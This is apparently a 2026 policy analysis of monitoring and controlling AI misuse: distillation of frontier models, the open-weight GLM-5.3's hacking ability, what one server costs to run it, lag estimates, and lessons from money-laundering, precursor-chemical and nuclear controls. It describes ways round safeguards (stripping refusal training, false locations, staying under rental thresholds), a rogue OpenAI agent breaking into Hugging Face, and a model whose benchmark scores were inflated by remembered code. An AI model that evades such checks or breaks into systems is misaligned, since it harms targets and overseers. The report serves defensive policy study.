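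In a government advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, which is Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable. Either the agencies know of a campaign that Anthropic left out, or one of the accounts is wrong. Both accounts could still be right about the cyber safeguards, which wouldn't necessarily stop someone from collecting Fable's general reasoning.

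Restricting use by subject is harder where legitimate and harmful work look alike. Anthropic's biology classifier is designed to keep novices from making known weapons, so it let two customers continue largely unimpeded with research on venoms and toxins, some of which could have led to medicines or to poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify an expert's intent, and that it can safely offer the strongest biological functions only to approved users whose institutions it can check. The users in these cases had gained access from unsupported regions by using false locations or intermediaries, so approval would need more evidence than an email address and a payment card.

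Even with perfect control over who uses the cyber functions, others could still build them elsewhere. Anthropic found in experiments that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. The distilled model gains general reasoning ability, which it can apply to those tasks. A laboratory without access to Mythos could therefore improve its own model's hacking skills by training it on enough of an ordinary Claude model's answers about programming.

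## Tests of open-weight models and what they leave to monitor

In August 2026 Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, the model it was developing when it tried to copy Fable's cyber capabilities. A company that finds misuse on its API can close the account, improve its filters or withdraw the model, but Zhipu has no such control over copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's computers.

### What publication changes

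The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and account bans all depend on controlling access to the model, so a developer can't apply them to every copy once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests affects every copy, but users can often remove that training, as researchers did with Llama 2.

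The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that anyone who hosts an open model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

The developer also cannot monitor how people use copies of the model they run themselves. The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so its requests did not need to pass through Zhipu's servers. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organisations running the model locally must do their own logging and monitoring. That may work at a bank, but a criminal could also run a private copy and would have no reason to monitor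 it.

Zhipu can't recall the model either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute it. If Zhipu deleted its own download page, other people could legally keep sharing their copies. *The Closing Window* rated release almost impossible to reverse. That rating was for far more dangerous models, but copies of GLM-5.3 are no easier to retrieve.

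### The hardware one copy needs

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but running it takes a powerful server. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the same base model as GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters according to Irregular. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the model card. The larger figure gives the more cautious estimate.)

At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 750 GB. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, enough for the weights and the text being processed. Operators can compress each parameter to half a byte, which lowers quality somewhat. The weights then take up 375 GB and fit on eight older H100s, which have 80 GB each.

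Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $5.60 an hour, so eight would cost about $45 an hour, or $32,000 a month. H200s may cost somewhat more. The table compares one eight-chip server with the thresholds in earlier sections.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | One eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| US remote access rule | 12 million TPP | About 127,000 TPP, or 1% |
| Job that Seferis and Fist would flag | 10^24 operations | Over 13 years of continuous use |
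| Cloud checks proposed by Heim and colleagues | Workloads costing at least tens of millions of dollars | About $390,000 a year |

Export rules are stricter about buying the chips than about renting them. A buyer in China needs a licensed seller for even one H200, but could rent eight in another country without reaching the remote access threshold. An American buyer needs no export licence.

One server with eight H200s could also support about 25 attempts a day at AISI's simulated network attacks. This estimate is based on GLM-5, an earlier model in the family, which has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token (TechBriefly, 2026). By a common rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter, each token takes 80 billion operations, so the server could process about 2.5 billion tokens a day at 30% utilisation. AISI allows at most 100 million tokens per attempt.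 The true number of attempts is probably lower, because 30% is optimistic for running a model, but a customer could rent 94 of these servers and stay under the remote access threshold.

### Measuring the lag

Whether an open model can replace a closed one depends on how capable it is. Epoch AI compares models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. In an earlier analysis, it found a gap of three months, or 7 points.

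Those two ways of expressing the gap don't agree very well. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart. Individual models can also lag by more than the average. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi. Some of that error probably affects all the models alike and would cancel out in a comparison.

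An average over many subjects can also hide a longer lag in one of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

In one of its two direct tests of cyber capability, AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as analysing a program or exploiting a website, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind.

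The second test used simulated company networks. The main one requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI therefore reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

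AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results can't show how often an attack on a well-defended company would succeed. AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length network run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for each attempt with Claude. The extra attempts could make up for some of the difference in skill, but they wouldn't help with a step the model can't do.

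### GLM-5.3

AISI saw a large jump in cyber capability in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. It warned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would match that jump. GLM-5.3 came out the following month and was the first serious test of whether they would.

CAISI, a government centre, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Its assessment, published on 17 September, also put the model about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag. On a cyber version of Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scores the same as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated this result in *The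 Epoch Brief* in late October.

In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, The Straits Times reports. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also found that the model's safeguards offer little protection against misuse. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the results are unflattering to Anthropic too, because a free model nearly matched one it had kept from the public.

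Irregular's tests show a much larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

This may be partly because small differences add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps and any failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 97% of the time would finish 74% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would finish only 35%. An open model could therefore be almost as good at writing an exploit but far behind at carrying out a whole operation. AISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern, since the model's lag was longer on the networks than on the narrow tasks.

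Remembering public code from training can also inflate a model's scores. When Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on flaws planted in open-source software, remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also use remembered code, so it may distort absolute scores more than comparisons between open and closed models.

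The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate, from Lyptus Research, based on 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Lyptus measured the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a human needs to do the task.

| Measurement | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
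| Epoch AI, general index | Best since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates agree fairly well, given how different the tests are. A lag of four to seven months seems a reasonable summary for cyber work, though it is less certain for long attacks than for single tasks.

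### What the delay is worth

Keeping the best models closed gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time before anyone can download something similar. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview first to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights came out about four and a half months after Mythos Preview.

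But finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's owner writes a fix and users install it. Anthropic's count doesn't show how many of the 10,000 flaws reached that stage before GLM-5.3 appeared. The delay also helps only defenders who have access to the closed model. A hospital that gets access two months after the first defenders loses nearly half of the four and a half months.

Attackers may not have to wait for the open version. The hackers described in the previous section used Claude through ordinary or stolen accounts. The lag before an open model catches up is therefore the period when attackers depend on an API where somebody might notice them. Distillation could shorten that period. If Anthropic's new restrictions on copying have much effect, the lag should grow in 2027, though changes in chip supply could also lengthen it.

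Open-weight models are already capable enough for some misuse, so their lag behind the frontier does not prevent it. The studio that ran thousands of invented people on dating apps needed a model that could hold a conversation, which open models have done for years. The lag matters more when an attacker needs the newest capability, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software.

Biology is harder to judge because AISI's figures cover only cyber tasks, and AISI warns against applying them to anything else. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. That is evidence about what the model will answer, but not about how much its answers would help someone in a laboratory.

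The danger from open models can also grow while their lag stays constant. Lyptus estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models are 5.7 months behind closed ones. On these estimates, open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can, but they match today's closed models within six months and surpass them after a year. Controlling closed models delays access to a given capability, so its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

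### Who benefits from open weights

Defenders use open models too. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, said it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. This one case doesn't show that a closed model would have done worse. But a security team often works with code and records it can't send to another company, and running a model on its own servers avoids that problem.

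Despite its warnings, AISI takes other advantages of open models seriously. Users can adapt them to their own work and pay only for computing, and no provider can change or withdraw a model they rely on. Foreign users had reason to value that independence in mid-2026, when the US government briefly required licences before they could use Anthropic's strongest models. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team.

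The case for open-weight models is strongest for countries that can't train their own. Gomes cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Other countries can download smaller models that run on ordinary servers and adapt them to local languages and institutions. Renting access to a closed model would be cheap, but it would send their data abroad and leave them dependent on the provider.

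These benefits don't require every new model to be open as soon as it is finished. If the model with the strongest hacking skills is released six months late, a government office that wants to translate documents loses little, though a security team that needs the best available tool loses more. The harm from a release also depends on what people can already download. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, withholding a model that is worse at hacking would protect almost nobody, but the first open model that is better at it will add a new risk.

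### What can still be monitored or controlled

Publication ends the developer's control of the model, but other people still have chances to intervene before and after it.

| Stage | Monitoring | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reporting large runs | Denying chips or computing |
| Before publication | Testing the model | Delaying or withholding the weights |
| Hosting platforms | Recording requests and downloads | Filtering requests, removing models |
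| Rented chips | Checking customers and workloads | Refusing or capping rentals |
| The target | Watching its own systems | None over the AI; it can fix its flaws |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is too high to cover most open models. Epoch AI's estimates for leading open models from May 2025 to January 2026, including Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, range from 4.0 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^24, all below the threshold. These models do exceed 10^23, which the European Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but that status carries lighter duties.

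Epoch AI gives no training compute figure for the GLM-5 family. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 40 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 operations after training on about 42 trillion tokens. A regulator who knew only the base model's exact training compute would have rated GLM-5.3 the same as GLM-5.2. Zhipu says that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, the further training of a finished base model, and that its scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. The company also says it didn't expect cyber skills to develop so fast.

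Chip controls may contribute to the lag by making training slower or more expensive, but nobody has separated their effect from that of other causes. They may also be constraining Zhipu less, since TechBriefly reports that the company trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips.

**Testing before publication.** Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its API on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model in between. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Neither agency could have stopped a Chinese company from publishing, so the testing was only monitoring, but an alarming result would have given defenders up to 11 days' warning.

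Zhipu announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. The delay shows that an open-model developer will sometimes wait voluntarily. But two weeks is only about a tenth of the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3's release, and the model Zhipu published after the tests had little protection against misuse.

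A longer delay before release would be the most effective control available for open models, because it affects every copy at once. But it would have to bind every developer near the frontier. If one company waited six months and a rival published after two weeks, users would download the rival's model.

Many people use open models through hosting companies such as Together and Fireworks, which both appear in Epoch AI's test records. These hosts can read requests and close accounts much as Anthropic can, and, as Ansari noted, their filters can still work after a model is fine-tuned.

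Hosts could probably catch careless misusers this way, but there is no public record of how many they catch. They also have less incentive to monitor than Anthropic does, since a host didn't build the model and can lose a customer to a competitor running an identical copy. Reading every request invades customers' privacy, and some customers choose open models to avoid this.

Sites that distribute weights can monitor less. Hugging Face could record who downloads a model, but not what they do with it. Gomes reports that by 2025 the site hosted more than two million public models, many of them altered versions of others. Removing a version that someone had modified for crime would make it harder for casual users to find, but people who already had a copy could upload it elsewhere.

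A cloud provider can't read the requests sent to a model on a rented server, and renting eight chips won't trigger any of the thresholds above. Running thousands of copies of a model at once would take far more chips, so a provider that checks large rentals might find a criminal service or a state campaign. No published test has shown that a provider could tell either one from an ordinary business serving the same open model.

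Lower thresholds would cover small users, including an enormous number of honest ones. According to *The Closing Window*, containing a catastrophically dangerous model would require monitoring even small clusters that could run it. For GLM-5.3, that would include single servers in universities, hospitals and offices.

A target's own defences work whichever model an attacker uses and wherever that model runs. A company that has installed a security update is protected from attacks on the flaw it fixes, whether they come from Claude, GLM-5.3 or a human hacker. The company can also monitor its own network for intruders without cooperation from Zhipu or a cloud provider. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

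The evidence for this approach is promising but incomplete. Defenders with Mythos Preview found a great many flaws, and Hugging Face used an open model to help respond to an attack. Nobody has yet published a test of GLM-5.3 against a network with active defenders. Such a test would be the best way to find out how much ordinary security reduces the model's success rate. AISI could run one by adding a defence team, with and without AI tools, to the networks it already uses.

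## How monitoring of intermediaries has worked in finance, drugs and nuclear trade

Governments monitored banks, chemical suppliers and nuclear sites long before anyone proposed tracking AI chips, so researchers have had decades to study how people got around the monitoring. In one case they could measure how quickly an illegal market recovered after officials closed its main suppliers.

### Suspicious activity reports

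The KYC duties that governments want cloud providers to adopt come from the fight against money laundering, which means disguising criminal income so that its owner can spend it. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces the American rules to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep customer records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Later laws made banks verify their customers' identities and report suspicious behaviour. Banks send these suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, an office of the US Treasury, without telling the customer. Investigators can search FinCEN's database.

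All of that is monitoring. Control comes from other powers, such as those to freeze and confiscate assets and, since 1994, to prosecute anyone who runs an unauthorised money-transfer business.

People soon found ways around the rules. Some split their cash into deposits below $10,000, which Congress then banned. Seferis and Fist named compute structuring after this practice. As banks looked harder at transactions, launderers had more reason to use money-transfer businesses. Congress extended the rules to those businesses, but the tax authority reportedly supervises them badly. Others hid behind shell companies or used cryptocurrencies. FinCEN confirmed in 2013 that its rules covered virtual currencies, but compliance seems to have stayed low for years because officials rarely enforced the rules.

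Banks and other firms filed about 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap can't tell how much of the increase reflects better detection and how much comes from banks filing weak reports to protect themselves. Specific guidance seems to help. In 2022 FinCEN examined 7,000 reports and found 454 about transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, officials and people under sanctions, most of which cited FinCEN's earlier advice on what to look for.

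### How much criminal money governments seize

Critics usually judge the system by the share of criminal money that governments confiscate. Judge and Kashyap cite a 2011 United Nations estimate of 0.2% and a 2016 estimate of 1.1% by Europol, the EU's police agency. They describe the Europol figure as the share of illegal activity detected, but interest.co.nz quotes Europol as saying that 98.9% of estimated criminal profits "are not confiscated". Police can detect a crime without recovering the money, so the detection rate is probably higher than 1.1%.

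Ronald Pol, the harshest critic of anti-money laundering policy, concludes in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his underlying figures, which are about $3 billion recovered each year, $3 trillion in criminal proceeds and $300 billion in compliance costs.

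Nobody knows the true total of criminal proceeds, but even if it were $300 billion, a tenth of Pol's figure, governments would still recover only 1%. Seizures may also be a poor measure of success, since a system that deterred most laundering would seize little too. Pol's earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths?*, calls the seizure rate only an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Levi (2022), in *Perceptions of Money Laundering and of the Legitimacy of AML*, suggests the measure is popular partly because recovered proceeds give officials a target the public can picture.

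The seizure rate also leaves out much of what investigators do with the reports. In a US government audit's survey of staff at six law-enforcement agencies, 72% of respondents said they had used the reports in existing investigations between 2015 and 2018. The tax authority found that a bank or other firm had filed a report related to the main suspect in more than 83% of the criminal investigations it recommended for prosecution over three years. Neither figure shows how many cases would have failed without the reports, because some filings may have started an investigation while others added nothing to it.

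A tax amnesty gives a better idea of how much existing monitoring had failed to find. In 2009 the US tax authority offered reduced penalties to people who disclosed offshore accounts. More than 100,000 people used that programme and related ones, and paid over $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. These people reported themselves, so a count of confiscated criminal proceeds would presumably miss what they paid.

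Ferwerda (2018) notes in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* that practically every country now has an anti-money laundering system. Researchers therefore lack a good comparison group, and nobody has measured how much laundering these systems deter or how long the effect of any one rule lasts. Still, the seizure estimates strongly suggest that most criminals keep their money despite bank monitoring.

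### The methamphetamine shutdown of 1995

The evidence on drugs is better because the US government once acted suddenly. Methamphetamine producers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, cold medicine ingredients that require a large industrial plant to make. The Oregonian's *Unnecessary Epidemic* reported that nine factories made most of the world's supply, so they were a chokepoint, though production was much less concentrated than in chip packaging, which TSMC dominates.

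A 1988 law regulated the two chemicals as bulk powder, and producers switched to tablets. A 1993 law then required sellers of ephedrine tablets to keep records. It also let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine.

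In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared the drug market before and after the shutdown. Because the interruption was large and abrupt, they could link changes in price and purity to it.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
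| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of substantial reductions in property or violent crime. Still, closing just two companies halved hospital admissions for a few months, which is a considerable benefit.

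The study's main weakness is that it compares one market with itself over time, so other events in 1995 could have contributed to the result. The DEA's work abroad may be one such event. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that over the 18 months ending in 1995, the agency and foreign officials blocked or seized about 200 tons of ephedrine bound for drug cartels.

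Producers had found a replacement before the shutdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*, they switched to pseudoephedrine tablets after the DEA began requiring ephedrine makers to keep detailed sales records and report every buyer. Makers of pseudoephedrine tablets did not have to do either. Between August 1994 and June 1995, one family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of the tablets to methamphetamine dealers, about 100 times what manufacturers sold to the region's hospitals and pharmacies over the same period.

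Most of those sales came before May 1995, which suggests that record-keeping and reporting had already driven some buyers away from ephedrine. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring can displace users, although buyers may also have feared that the DEA would use its new power to close their suppliers. The existing trade in tablets may help explain why the price recovered in only four months.

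### Restricting cold medicines

States later tried to close the pharmacy route. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 of them restricted sales of cold medicines that contained either chemical. Most limited how much a customer could buy and required identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook of buyers.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that had adopted restrictions with states that hadn't yet. This is a stronger design than the 1995 study's, because a national trend would affect both groups. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But they found no increase in the quality-adjusted price and no significant change in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients. Users apparently bought methamphetamine from elsewhere, and the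 DEA reported rising imports from Mexico around that time.

Having fewer home laboratories is a real gain, since they produce toxic waste and can injure people, but the laws didn't reduce drug use. Even this study, the best-designed one on precursors, can't separate the effect of monitoring through logbooks from the effect of control through purchase limits. States usually adopted the two together, so the researchers dated each state's law from whichever restriction came first.

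Researchers disagree about whether action closer to the source lasts longer. In March 2007 Mexico closed a chemical company accused of illegally importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine. A study led by the University of Arizona linked the closure to a fall in American methamphetamine use that had lasted about eight years (described in R&D World, 2016).

A lasting chemical shortage should have kept methamphetamine expensive, but *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA data showing that the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. According to the US Department of Justice, Mexican traffickers had adapted by late 2008 with new smuggling routes, unrestricted chemicals and other production methods. The closure may have started a decline in use that continued for other reasons, but a chemical shortage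 probably couldn't have sustained it for eight years.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, each country declared its material, and inspectors checked that none of it went missing. They normally visited only agreed points inside declared facilities. Supplier countries promised not to sell specialised nuclear equipment unless the material it processed would be under inspection.

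Iraq accepted these inspections while running a secret weapons programme in places they did not cover. At the Tuwaitha research centre, inspectors came twice a year and visited little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) lists Iraq's activities in other buildings there, including separating plutonium and operating equipment to enrich uranium. Iraq was also building larger plants elsewhere in the country.

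Iraq carefully avoided the monitored route when it obtained uranium for its secret nuclear programme. It declared the uranium concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal and didn't misuse it. For the secret programme, it produced more than 100 tons of its own, in a form from so early in the fuel cycle that it didn't have to report how much it made or where. It could also legally build a nuclear plant without telling the IAEA until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

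Iraq's nuclear programme still needed foreign equipment, including high-voltage power supplies and parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Exporting countries had no duty to tell the IAEA about these sales. In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, some governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's centrifuge purchases but didn't pass the evidence to the agency. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the evidence may not have identified any site to inspect.

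Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. They had monitored Iraq's declared sites for years without detecting it. At an IAEA meeting in 1991, Australia's representative said that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium even inside inspected facilities.

The inspections did make it riskier to divert declared material. Rosenthal and colleagues say that no country has diverted a significant amount of it under these agreements. Iraq eventually tried a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel, with a deadline of April 1991 for the first stage. The IAEA later judged that this would have been "a blatant and readily detectable violation". The threat of detection had protected the fuel until then, but Iraq no longer cared about being caught and was ready to go ahead. Air raids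 stopped the work in January 1991.

### Wider inspections and the Khan network

The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997 to help inspectors find undeclared nuclear work. Countries that adopt it report far more about their nuclear industries and give inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also ask to visit other places when they find an inconsistency, and they can take swabs that reveal microscopic traces of nuclear material.

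Those swabs had already proved useful in North Korea. In 1992 its government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples indicated several operations. The IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The monitoring had worked, but neither the Security Council nor anyone else had enough power to make North Korea comply.

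The protocol is also voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts 132 ratifications among countries without nuclear weapons by September 2021. Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in 2016 but had stopped by then. The protocol's trade rules are weaker than the IAEA's original proposal, under which countries would have reported both imports and exports and inspectors would have verified them. The final text requires countries to report only exports, without systematic checks, and leaves out equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses.

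Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, ran the best-known route around supplier controls. He had worked for a Dutch engineering company in the 1970s and taken centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered components from workshops in several countries, including Malaysia, and shipped many of them through Dubai. In October 2003, after American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, officials intercepted a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

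The network had operated for well over a decade. Controls on established exporters had little effect on a workshop that could make precision metal parts without knowing their purpose. Export reports would not have exposed these sales either, because governments can't report shipments they don't know about.

### How far the comparisons hold for AI

| Scheme | Monitored | Controlled | Way around | How long the effect lasted |
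|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reporting | Customers and transactions | Assets and unauthorised money businesses | Shell companies, less supervised businesses, cryptocurrencies | Unmeasured |
| Ephedrine, 1995 | Sales | Two major suppliers | Pseudoephedrine tablets | 4 months for price, up to 18 for the rest |
| Cold medicines, 2004–06 | Buyers | Quantities sold | Methamphetamine from elsewhere | Fewer laboratories, but no measured fall in use |
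| Iraq before 1991 | Declared material | Specialised exports | Domestic uranium, undeclared sites, unreported imports | Declared material stayed in place until the crash programme |
| Supplier controls, to 2003 | Licensed exports | Specialised equipment | The Khan network | The network sold parts for over a decade |

Advanced chips resemble centrifuge parts and ephedrine in that few companies can make them and most buyers are honest. But a chip market should recover from a shutdown more slowly than the methamphetamine market did, because drug producers could replace ephedrine with a similar chemical sold in corner shops, and TSMC's factories have no such readily available substitute. On the other hand, drug producers use up ephedrine and soon need more, while a smuggled chip can work for years, so closing a chip dealer affects only new supply and not the chips already in use.

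Researchers could study such a closure much as Dobkin and Nicosia studied theirs. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a single large suspected supplier, on 24 November 2026. Comparing weekly prices of smuggled chips in China before and after that date might show whether supply tightened and how long any shortage lasted. But the remote access rule took effect only five days before the blacklisting, so it would be hard to separate the effects of the two.

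Chip regulators can also count the chips that leave the factory, since Nvidia knows how many it has sold. This gives them an advantage over financial regulators, because nobody knows how much criminal money exists.

A complete register of Nvidia's chips would not cover a data centre full of Huawei's, just as accurate records of imported uranium did not cover the uranium Iraq made itself. Nuclear inspectors can partly solve this problem by looking for physical traces. The nearest equivalent in AI is Depue's test for traces of the training hardware, which works only on published models.

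Monitoring a model API is more like monitoring a bank, because a private company has to pick out a few suspicious customers from millions of ordinary ones. But a bank gets more chances to catch them, because criminals usually want to spend their money in the legal economy, so it may pass through a bank again years later. Someone who downloads an open-weight model never has to return to its developer.

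None of the three older fields has anything quite like model weights, which can be copied without giving up the original and cannot be recalled after an open release. An ephedrine supplier that sells a drum to one producer has one fewer to sell to the next, and officials can seize the drum or stop the next delivery. Khan's centrifuge designs are the closest parallel, because he could sell the same drawings to several countries, but his customers still had to obtain thousands of precision parts and enough uranium.

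A shortage of physical material can delay a weapons program for years even when the knowledge has already spread. In 1993 the CIA thought that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, according to exportcontrols.info. It estimated that Iraq would still need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb if sanctions and inspections ended, although buying the material illegally could cut that to less than a year. A state that wants to train its own frontier model faces a comparable shortage of chips, but a group that only wants to run GLM-5.3 needs one server with eight chips.
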